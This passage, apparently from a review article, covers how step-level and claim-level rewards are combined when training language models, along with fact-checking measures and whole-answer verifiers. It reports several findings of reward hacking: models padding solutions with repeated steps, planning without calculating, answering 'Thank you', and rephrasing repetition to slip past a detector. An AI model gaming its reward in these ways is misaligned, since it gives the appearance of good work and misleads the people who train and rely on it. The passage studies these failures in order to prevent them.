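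Two familiar remedies also failed. With a penalty subtracted for each step, adding nonsense or repeating the middle step still raised the score by a large amount. Taking the mean of the step scores instead of the sum gave the padded solution a higher score once it repeated the final sentence often enough. Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

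### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that make padding unprofitable. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

r_clip(k) = min(r(k) − η, 0),

where r(k) is short for the PRM's score at step k. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.2 loses 0.3. No step can earn a positive reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. In the synthetic tests, returns under Clip fell as the repetition grew. However, Clip gives a good step no more than it gives a missing one. A model can improve this part of its reward by leaving out a difficult step, and only the reward for the final answer discourages it from doing so.

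The second rule, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution of K steps,

- step k earns r(k) − r(k+1) if k is less than K − 1,
- step K − 1 earns r(K−1),
- step K, the last, earns 0.

These rewards telescope too. The rewards from step k onwards add up to r(k), so the total for the whole solution is the first step's score, however many steps follow.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order, which changes what the model learns. If the PRM's score were the potential, shaping without discounting would give step k the reward r(k) − r(k−1), and the rewards from step k onwards would add up to the final potential minus r(k−1). The model has already written step k − 1 when it chooses step k, so if all finished solutions have the same potential, its choice doesn't affect this total. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add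 up to r(k), which does depend on the choice. In effect, Delta rewards each step with its own score and ignores later scores. This removes the gain from padding but also loses Ng and colleagues' guarantee. An empty sentence that scores 0.98 can still be rewarded more than a necessary calculation that scores 0.7, unless the reward for the final answer outweighs the difference.

| Reward during training | Problems solved |
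|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.2% (after one pass) |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

This is strong evidence against summing step scores, because the PRM was the same throughout and only the treatment of its scores changed. It is weaker evidence that step scores are useful, because using both rules improved on training with final answers alone by less than a percentage point. The team repeated the comparison on five other models and again found differences of less than a point, one negative. The gains were somewhat larger, between 0.4 and 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next word.

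### Rewarding a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues abandon the sum altogether. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. If r_1, …, r_n are the step scores and step w has the lowest, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

The steps before the worst one receive the same score as it does because they led the model to write it, while later steps receive nothing because they cannot change the minimum.

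The example is an invented four-step solution that goes wrong at step 3. The PRM in PURE can give negative scores. The table applies Delta and Clip, with a threshold of 0.5, to the same scores and leaves out any reward for the final answer.

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum | Return under Delta | Return under Clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the solution | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
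| 2. Choose a formula | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| 3. Calculate, with an error | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| 4. State the result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Summing the step scores gives the first step a return of 1.4 even though the solution is wrong, and each further planning step that scores 0.9 would add another 0.9. If the return is the minimum score instead, planning steps add nothing to it, and the error lowers the return of every step that led to it.

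PURE can run on existing training software because a reweighting of the scores does the work. Each score r_i becomes

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

where T is a temperature. The lower the score, the larger its weight, and as T approaches zero the worst step gets all of it. The software then adds up the new scores as usual. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which in the example puts 99.9% of the weight on step 3.

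They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from their training runs. The first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out, with the first error at step 5. When the scores were summed, the three planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps had negative returns. Step 4 was correct and scored 0.90, but its return was negative because errors followed it. An algorithm that learns from these returns makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. With the reweighted scores, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at step 5.

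The training runs went as this example suggests. With the sum, the model learned to describe solutions without carrying them out. For one trigonometry problem, it gave seven steps of advice about which identities to apply but never substituted a number. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for correct final answers did not prevent this. With the minimum, the same PRM raised the average to 49.3%. On one benchmark, the model reached the same accuracy as with final-answer rewards in about 30% as many training steps.

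### What the minimum did not prevent

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, and the sum explains only one of them:

- **Thinking without solving.** This is the behaviour that the sum produced.
- **Writing everything as one step.** The algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group. One way of calculating that comparison penalised answers with more steps, so the model stopped using the blank lines that separate steps. A different calculation fixed this.
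- **Writing nothing relevant.** The model answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or gave no answer at all. This happened in every run that used only PRM scores, and in the main run with the minimum it began at step 270.

Cheng and colleagues blame the third kind on the PRM, which scores each step without access to what follows. "Thank you" is harmless as an opening, and the PRM has no information that the answer stops there. But the minimum contributes as well. Using it in place of the sum removes a reward for writing too much, but also rewards leaving out the weakest step. A correct solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a minimum of 0.7, and stopping after the second step raises it to 0.8. Under the sum, the full solution would have scored higher, at 3.3 to 1.7.

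To fix this, they supplied correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and rewarded the model for matching them. The table shows three models' averages over the five benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers to all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, combined by the minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
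| Step scores, and final answers to 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The combined reward did best on every model, which supports the claim that step scores add something to final answers. The most impressive figure, 53.3%, needs some caution because almost all of the lead comes from AMC23, a test of 40 questions. The combined reward reached 82.5% on that test, while the other two rewards reached 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three rewards average between 45% and 46%.

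A few correct answers did not prevent collapse indefinitely either. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 365. Until step 360, the highly repetitive solutions were all wrong. At step 361, some long and repetitive solutions reached the right answer and earned the full reward, and within five updates the model was repeating itself almost everywhere. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and treating these solutions as incorrect, but this hardly helped because the model learned to repeat the same content in different words.

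The minimum does not discourage repetition because repeated steps leave it unchanged, and the reweighted version can even reward repetition slightly. At T = 0.1, a solution with one step at 0.8 and three at 0.9 scores 0.85, and ten more steps at 0.9 raise this to 0.88. The combined score can never exceed the highest step score, whereas under the sum the same ten steps would add 9.

### The trouble with harmless detours

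A good solution can contain a bad step, as when the model tries an approach, notices that it fails and starts again. If the step scores are 0.9, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, with the failed attempt at step 2, the minimum is −0.5, the same as for a solution that stops at the failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues list backtracking among the habits that improve reasoning, but their rule gives a return of zero to the steps where the model notices and repairs its mistake.

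Part of their argument for the minimum is that researchers already use it to choose among finished solutions. They cite Lightman and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which trained a PRM on simulated continuations, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. But Lightman and colleagues preferred the product of the step scores, and *Lessons* favoured the last score for PRMs trained on simulated continuations. Such a PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so the minimum scores a solution by its least promising step, even if the next step fixed the problem.

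Selection is also a less demanding test than training, because it leaves the model unchanged. The model will rarely answer with just "Thank you", so a rule that would rank this answer first can still select well.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, raise the objection about detours and propose a different weighting, which they call step-attention. They first add a bonus to each score p_i that favours early steps:

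Q_i = p_i + 1/√(i + 1),

with i counted from zero. The weight of step j, as seen from step i, is then proportional to exp(Q_i Q_j / T). The reward averages the weighted scores over all i and divides the result by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps, so that longer solutions earn less.

The weights grow with Q_j, so steps with higher scores count for more. This solves the problem of detours by largely ignoring bad steps, including those that make the final answer wrong. At the temperature of 0.3 that Li and colleagues used, if four steps each score 0.9, lowering the third score to 0.1 reduces the reward by less than 1%. Their training also rewarded correct final answers, which would catch many of the errors that this weighting misses.

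Li and colleagues compared step-attention with the minimum, the mean and the maximum on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose fastest with step-attention and hardly at all with the maximum. Solutions became shorter during training with step-attention and longer with the other three rules. But only step-attention includes the division by ln(n + e), which may explain most of the difference in length, rather than the weights.

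### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Shaping theory suggests a way to handle both detours and repetition. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the reward an agent can still expect from its current state. For a half-written solution, that is roughly the chance of reaching the right answer, which PRMs trained on simulated continuations already estimate. A step's reward can then be how much it changes this chance.

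*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) develops this idea by measuring the chance of success with a separate model, the prover, which continues the solution from each point. Suppose the prover succeeds 40% of the time before a step and 70% of the time after it. The step earns 0.3. Repeating it leaves the chance at 70% and earns nothing. A mistake that lowers the chance to 10% earns −0.6, and a correction that restores it to 70% earns 0.6, so the two cancel out. With a fixed prover, the rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so padding cannot push the total above 1. The prover's estimates can still be wrong, and a model may learn to write whatever inflates them.

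Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a related reward from probabilities of failure. Their conditional reward model (CRM) estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the potential is log S(t) and there is no discounting, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards for all T steps of a solution add up to log S(T). This is the product rule in logarithmic form, with the conditional probabilities that the rule strictly requires. No step's reward can be above zero, so repetition cannot raise the total. A mistake that the model can still repair should reduce the total only slightly, because h(t) covers only mistakes that rule out the right answer.

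Zhang and colleagues use the shaping theorem to justify this reward, but its guarantee doesn't apply to training without final-answer rewards. The theorem covers terms added to an existing reward, and here there is no existing reward. It also assumes that all episodes end at the same potential, whereas log S(T) differs from one finished solution to another. The model maximises the CRM's estimate that the solution is right, divided among the steps, so the reward is only as reliable as that estimate.

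In their experiments without final-answer rewards, ordinary PRM scores led to the familiar pattern of rising reward, falling accuracy and almost complete repetition. Training with the CRM remained stable and solved 77.8% of the problems in MATH500, a subset of MATH, compared with 76.0% for PURE and 71.6% for the ordinary PRM. The CRM's largest lead over PURE was 43.3% to 26.6% on the 2024 AIME competition, but that is a difference of only five questions out of 30. When both methods also received final-answer rewards, PURE did better on MATH500 and the CRM did better on the other five tests. This comparison isolates the effect of how scores are combined less well than Gao and colleagues' does, because the CRM also learns its scores differently.

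A method from November 2026 avoids adding up scores over later steps at all. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each action of an AI agent, it estimated the probability p that the action made progress. The training credit for the action was

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

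where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all the actions in eight attempts at the same task. They added this credit to the usual signal from the outcome. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 66.3% with the outcome alone to 90.0%. In a simulated online shop, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

Each action receives credit only for its own score, much as in Delta. Fan and colleagues state that this is not potential-based shaping and can change what the agent ends up learning. In the shop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored below average while searching scored well above it. This credit would have taught the agent to browse and rarely buy, which is close to what happened with the bicycle. Fan and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, and relied on the outcome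 reward to teach the agent when to search and when to buy.

The rule for combining scores probably explains only part of their success. For the household tasks, the scoring model was instructed not to give credit for repeating a move or returning to a searched place without a reason. It also received a log of the whole attempt, including whether it had succeeded. It could therefore detect idle steps that a scorer with less context would have passed.

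## The case for letting each score see the rest of the answer

Some researchers think that what the scorer is given matters more than how its scores are combined. In their view, each piece can still be scored separately as long as the scorer also has the rest of the answer, or at least the parts that affect what the piece means.

In the drain cleaner answer, a scorer that sees only the earlier sentences can mark down the instruction to rinse after five minutes, but adding that instruction still raises the sum of the scores from 3.5 to 3.6. A scorer that sees the whole answer can also mark down the earlier instruction to wait thirty minutes. If both contradictory sentences score 0.1, the sum falls to 2.8. Full context can therefore remove the incentive to add a contradictory sentence, even though that incentive seemed to come from summing the scores.

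Contradiction is the main fault that context should expose, and it needs a careful definition. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which studies faults in the answers of models that handle both images and text, counts two passages as contradictory only if they

- concern the same object, quantity or conclusion,
- use the same conditions, time and way of measuring,
- cannot both be true, and
- both stand as claims in the final answer, with neither withdrawn nor offered as an alternative.

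An answer that identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun* and ends by calling it a bronze *ding* meets this definition, but one that first suggests a *zun* and then corrects itself does not. Splitting an answer into claims often removes the information the definition depends on, such as the object, the date or the correction.

### Checking a biography against one person

The merged biography of Dick Hanley gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970, and the checker could use a different man's page for each. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee propose a measure called D-FActScore that closes this gap in four steps:

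1. A language model splits the paragraph into atomic claims, as in FActScore.
2. Two claims go into the same group if a reader without outside knowledge may think they concern the same individual.
3. For each group, the system finds the person in the knowledge source who best matches the claims.
4. The checker compares every claim in the group with that person's page and no other.

If the claims A_y of an answer y form N groups A_{y,1}, …, A_{y,N}, and C_i* is the page chosen for group i, the score is

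D-FS(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ_i Σ_{a ∈ A_{y,i}} 1[C_i* supports a].

This is still a mean, so only the evidence for each claim has changed. The method never compares two claims directly, but each group has a single page, so two contradictory claims in the same group should not both pass, as long as each keeps its date and conditions.

To test the measure, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave language models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. One model's biography of the explorer John Hemming included a second John Hemming's school and a third's physics degree. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

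| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |

The ranking of the two open models reversed. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. A reward based on FActScore would have favoured the copying. But the names were chosen to cause confusion, so these figures do not show how common merged biographies are in ordinary use.

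Training would need an automated version, and the one Chiang and Lee built detects less of the problem. With GPT-3.5 sorting the claims into groups, the drop for Llama was 8.9 points instead of 16.4. The automated version still ranked the three models in the same order as the human annotators.

D-FActScore also needs a page about one identifiable subject, which most practical advice lacks. It checks claims but not the links between them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that explains the population of Tokyo by the height of Mount Fuji. Both facts would pass, even though one doesn't explain the other.

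### Comparing claims with passages but not with each other

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) represents an answer as a network of claims and retrieved passages. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and each passage with 99%. A language model judges whether a passage entails or contradicts a claim, and an algorithm combines these judgments into a new probability for every claim. A claim counts as supported if it is more likely true than false.

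In their example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. A third passage then contradicts the second, which weakens the evidence against the claim and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

The network links claims to passages and, in its fullest version, passages to each other, but it does not link claims to each other. The team compared three versions on 157 human-labeled biographies, using Llama-3.1-70B for every judgment.

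| Relations in the network | F1 |
|---|---|
| Each claim with the passages retrieved for it | 0.71 |
| Each claim with all the passages | 0.83 |
| Each claim with all the passages, and the passages with each other | 0.83 |

FActScore's own checking method scored 0.73. The improvement came from using passages retrieved for one claim to check the others. Comparing the passages with each other added no measurable gain, because most related passages agreed.

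FactReasoner therefore detects contradictions between claims only indirectly. If a passage supports one claim and contradicts the other, the second becomes less probable. But both claims can be rated as probable if they have separate support. Suppose one product's label supports leaving drain cleaner in for thirty minutes, and another's supports rinsing after five. The labels don't contradict each other because they concern different products. If each label entails its instruction with probability 0.9, FactReasoner gives both instructions a probability of 0.89.

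Adding the missing relation might not be enough. If the network also included a contradiction between the two instructions, again with probability 0.9, the probability of each instruction would fall to 0.63, and each would still count as supported. The network would give a probability of only 0.30 that both are true, but the score does not use this figure because it counts claims one at a time.

FactReasoner does not compare an answer's claims with each other, though these comparisons would have taken the least compute. The biographies had 31 claims on average, and the system retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each claim, or up to 93 passages. That makes up to 2,883 pairs of a claim and a passage and 4,278 pairs of passages, but only 465 pairs of claims.

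### Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone

Another remedy puts the missing context into the claim itself, which researchers call decontextualisation. "She won a medal in 1986" becomes a sentence that names the athlete and the event. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, set out two criteria for a good rewrite:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim has the same meaning as it had in the answer.
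- **Minimality:** of the rewrites that achieve this, the best is the one that the largest number of documents would fully support.

The criteria conflict. "Ann Jansson" is ambiguous, and "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" may be enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and club makes the identification more certain, but a document that confirms the medal may mention neither, so a true claim can fail.

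Gunjal and Durrett tested several forms of rewriting on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person.

| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim, not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
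| SAFE's rewriting step | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but even the best missed about 61% of the unsupported claims, which are the most important ones for a reward to catch. The sample contained only about 116 unsupported claims, so molecular facts led the simple instruction by just six claims.

In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett looked for rewrites with so much added detail that one unsupported addition could get a true claim rejected. They found this problem in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's step and 9.6% with the simple instruction. A biography contains dozens of claims, so even a low rate can affect several.

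*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) avoids choosing between the small claim and its longer rewrite by giving the checker both, with an instruction to judge the claim and use the rewrite only as context. In one example, the claim that a Mexican wrestler began his wrestling career was true, but the rewrite failed because it gave him an alias that belongs to somebody else. The checker accepted the claim when it had both versions.

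They also measured how much these choices affect the score. The biographies and the checking model stayed the same throughout.

| What the checker received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small claims alone | 33.0% |
| Small claims with the original sentence as context | 41.5% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence | 44.6% |
| Small claims, each rewritten after splitting | 46.0% |
| Small claims with their rewritten versions as context | 46.4% |
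| Claims split from a rewritten sentence, with that sentence as context | 61.5% |

A developer could therefore nearly double a model's score without changing its answers. Some of the increase comes from repetition, since splitting a rewritten sentence can produce the same background fact repeatedly. Removing near-duplicates lowered the 44.6% to 40.9%.

Context mostly led the checker to accept claims it had rejected. When Wanner and colleagues produced the small claims and their rewritten versions in a single step, adding the rewritten version as context changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.48% from true to false. Many isolated claims had failed because the checker could not tell whom a pronoun such as "she" referred to. These figures measure how often verdicts changed, not whether they were correct, so the higher scores are not necessarily more accurate.

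### Where one claim ends and the next begins

The way a text is split can affect its score even when nobody adds context. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and found that FActScore changed with the method. One method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that the original text supported, and another produced 42.3. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to influence the result more than the wording of the instruction did.

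FActScore treats its score as a measure of the model that wrote the biography, but the score also depends on how the splitter divides the text into claims. This makes models harder to compare, and the problem could be worse in training, where a policy might learn to write sentences that split into many easy claims.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues took their splitting method from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the theory that complex facts consist of simple properties and relations. In a footnote they discuss Ludwig Wittgenstein's related theory, in which the simplest propositions are independent of one another. Wittgenstein later abandoned it, partly because propositions about colour seem as simple as possible but can still conflict. For example, "this spot is red" and "this spot is green" cannot both be true of the same spot. Splitting claims into smaller ones therefore does not guarantee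 that they are independent. The team's method does not require independence, but a checker that judges each claim alone cannot detect such a conflict unless its evidence rules out one of the colours.

The most recent proposal checks a small claim and its conditions together but scores them separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core statement, that France has a population of 64.5 million, and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The checker judges all three together and marks any part that is wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so a wrong year loses one unit out of three instead of the whole claim.

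On the same 157 biographies that Marinescu and colleagues used, TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than those of two other splitting systems, with each of five language models. The differences were small. With the largest Qwen model, TriQua's average error was 8.2 percentage points and VeriScore's was 9.0. When the team gave each whole claim a single verdict instead of scoring its parts, the error rose to 9.2 points.

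Partial credit assumes that the core statement is still worth something when a qualifier is wrong. That is reasonable for a population figure that is one year out of date, but dangerous when a sentence would earn half marks for giving the correct adult dose of a medicine as the dose for children.

Liu and colleagues also compared splitting claims with judging them whole, using short claims that came with their evidence. Judging them whole worked better, with an overall F1 of 86.2 against 85.9 for TriQua on the largest Qwen model and 87.6 against 83.5 on a smaller one. Keeping a short claim whole may therefore be the best way to preserve its context.

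### What PRMs do with the earlier steps

Most PRMs already receive the question and every earlier step, so they offer a test of whether context is enough. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from the data that Lightman and colleagues had collected and had GPT-4o insert specific faults. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Three of its nine categories concern relations between steps:

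- **Redundancy:** a step adds nothing and could go without affecting the solution.
- **Circularity:** the reasoning loops back to an earlier step.
- **Inconsistency:** a step conflicts with another step.

The score combines two F1 measures, one for flagging faulty steps and one for accepting sound ones. Random guessing scores 50.

| Scorer | Redundancy | Circularity | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
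| 14 open PRMs, average | 50.5 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open PRM overall | 50.4 | 58.8 | 71.1 |
| The PRM from the PURE project | 49.2 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Four proprietary language models, average | 64.6 | 62.0 | 68.6 |
| People | 80.2 | 81.7 | 85.0 |

The better PRMs use the earlier steps to find contradictions. But having the earlier steps made almost no difference to finding redundancy, and the average PRM did no better than chance at it. The result for PURE's PRM fits what happened when Cheng and colleagues trained with it, where some runs failed by producing long and repetitive solutions.

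The likely explanation is what PRMs learn to predict. A redundant step is usually true, and Lightman and colleagues counted steps that made no progress as positive. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes the usual target as whether a solution contains an error so far. A restatement adds no error, so even a PRM that predicted this target perfectly would accept it. The label also stays negative after the first mistake, so it doesn't show whether later steps contradict each other.

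PRMs also tend to be lenient. Song, Su and colleagues found that one model, ReasonEval-7B, classified 95.5% of sound steps correctly but only 21.2% of faulty ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current PRMs still often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, in which even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first decisive error.

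Developers can easily miss a weakness like this if they test a PRM only by having it choose among finished solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0 overall on PRMBench, below chance, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 65.5. Yet when each picked one of eight solutions, Math-Shepherd's choices were right 74.3% of the time and Qwen's 73.4%.

The scores in the table come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well today's strongest models would judge. The inserted faults are also artificial, although volunteers who checked a tenth of them judged over 92% of that sample to be correct. *R-PRM* (2025) and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still evaluate newer PRMs on the benchmark's categories, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists it among the standard tests of step-level errors.

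The same survey lists a newer test, *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), which sorts faults by the kind of reasoning in which they occur. It distinguishes a redundant premise from a redundant subproblem, and an inconsistent conclusion from an invalid one. This can show whether a PRM misses repetition in every kind of step or only in some.

If the problem is what scorers learn to look for, a designer can explicitly ask them to check how steps relate to each other. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chinese legal answers. Part of its reward scores the chain of reasoning for order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy. Non-redundancy covers both needless repetition and conflicting content across repeated steps. Training with a reward model based on these criteria improved the reasoning chains overall, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of penalising conflicts. Because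 the four scores are combined, an answer can also still offset a contradiction by doing well on the other three.

### The cost of comparing every piece with every other

The direct way to find contradictions is to compare all the pieces with each other. For n claims, this takes

n(n − 1)/2

checks, which is 1,225 for an answer with 50 claims, compared with 50 checks if each claim is judged alone. Errors multiply as well. If the checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, an answer with 50 consistent claims will receive about 12 false alarms. A reward that subtracts points for each one would push the policy towards short answers.

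Grouping the claims first reduces the number of checks. If the 50 claims fall into five groups of ten, comparing the claims within each group takes only 225 checks, but the system then misses any conflict between claims in different groups.

Even checking every pair is not always enough. Suppose an answer gives a patient three instructions:

1. "Take the tablet after breakfast."
2. "Eat breakfast after your blood test."
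3. "Have your blood test after taking the tablet."

Suppose an answer tells a patient to eat breakfast before taking a tablet, to have a blood test before breakfast, and to take the tablet before the blood test. The patient can follow any two of these instructions. The first and second give the order blood test, breakfast, tablet. The second and third give tablet, blood test, breakfast. The first and third give breakfast, tablet, blood test. But the patient can't follow all three, because each event would have to come before itself. A check of each pair would correctly return "consistent" all three times, so no rule for combining those results could reveal the fault.

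Checking every group of three among 50 claims takes 19,600 checks and can still miss a contradiction. A similar circle of four instructions can be followed if any one of them is removed, so it passes every check of three. The same construction works for any number of instructions, so no fixed group size catches every contradiction.

Researchers have begun to test conflicts that can't be found by comparing facts two at a time. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in models that process images, includes 1,212 test pairs built from chains of two facts. If a chair is to the left of a table and the table is to the left of a lamp, a claim that the chair is to the right of the lamp conflicts with the two facts together but with neither alone. The designers checked that the justification they recorded for each conflict failed without either one of the facts.

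A system can also check the whole set of statements at once. One prompt in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) has a language model judge only whether a list of statements is consistent. A comparison prompt has the model first identify contradictory pairs, which would miss the problem with the tablet. Checking the whole list takes one judgment instead of 1,225, but the model must then judge a long text, which splitting the answer was supposed to avoid.

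## The case for rewarding the answer as a whole

A judge that reads all the statements together can still score each one separately. A more radical option is to score only the complete answer. No piece is then rewarded by itself, so a model can't build up a high reward from empty steps, as a model did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

However, a single score for the whole answer does not guarantee that the scorer checks the whole answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an example from a small experiment in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on results that a program can check. Each prompt gives a table that turns the digits 1 and 2 into pairs of digits, and the model has to apply it to six digits and write out the twelve-digit result. The verifier checks only the last pair. Every correct result passes, but a result whose first ten digits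 are all wrong gets the same reward if the last pair is right.

### Rewarding the final answer

The outcome reward is the simplest whole-answer reward. Its best-known success is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without scoring any of its reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program compared each mathematical answer with the known result and ran each piece of code against tests. The only other reward was for using the required format. On the 2024 AIME competition, the share of problems solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to stop and recheck its work, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. Unlike the minimum step score, an outcome reward does not penalize harmless detours, such as a failed attempt on the way to a right answer.

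DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A PRM that is itself a model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the training process.

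The company still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged that they helped too little in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It added that its failures do not prove PRMs cannot work.

The third reason applies to any learned scorer, whether it scores steps or whole answers, and DeepSeek chose not to use either for reasoning tasks. Its verdict therefore compares a learned scorer of steps with a program that checks results, and these differ both in what they score and in whether they are learned. For general requests, DeepSeek did use a learned model to score the helpfulness of the final response, and found that long training against it could also lead to reward hacking. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

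An outcome reward does not penalize any of the four faults in the reasoning if the result is right. A solution can contradict itself, repeat itself or skip its justification and still earn the full reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance.

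### Judging a whole proof

A proof has no final number to compare, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to read whole proofs. This verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives the proof a single score:

- **1** if the proof is complete and rigorous,
- **0.5** if the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or missing details,
- **0** if there is a fatal error or a critical gap.

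Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward for each proof was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's rating was both part of the reward and the measure of improvement, so some of the gain may not be real.

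The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Leaving aside a check of the format, its reward is

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high only if the model's own score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds its self-assessment sound. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while calling the same proof perfect earns nothing.

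As the proofs improved, people needed more time to find the remaining errors. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. A proof scored 1 only if the meta-verifier confirmed none of these problems. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

Expert graders credited the final system with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. It needed a lot of computation, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The results show that a judge of whole proofs can guide training on very hard problems. They don't show that it works better than a PRM, because there was no matching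 run on step scores.

This judge handles contradiction and omission well, since a contradiction in a proof is normally a fatal error and a missing argument is a gap. It should also catch a bad order if a step relies on something the proof has not yet established. It is less likely to penalize repetition, because none of the three score levels mentions it.

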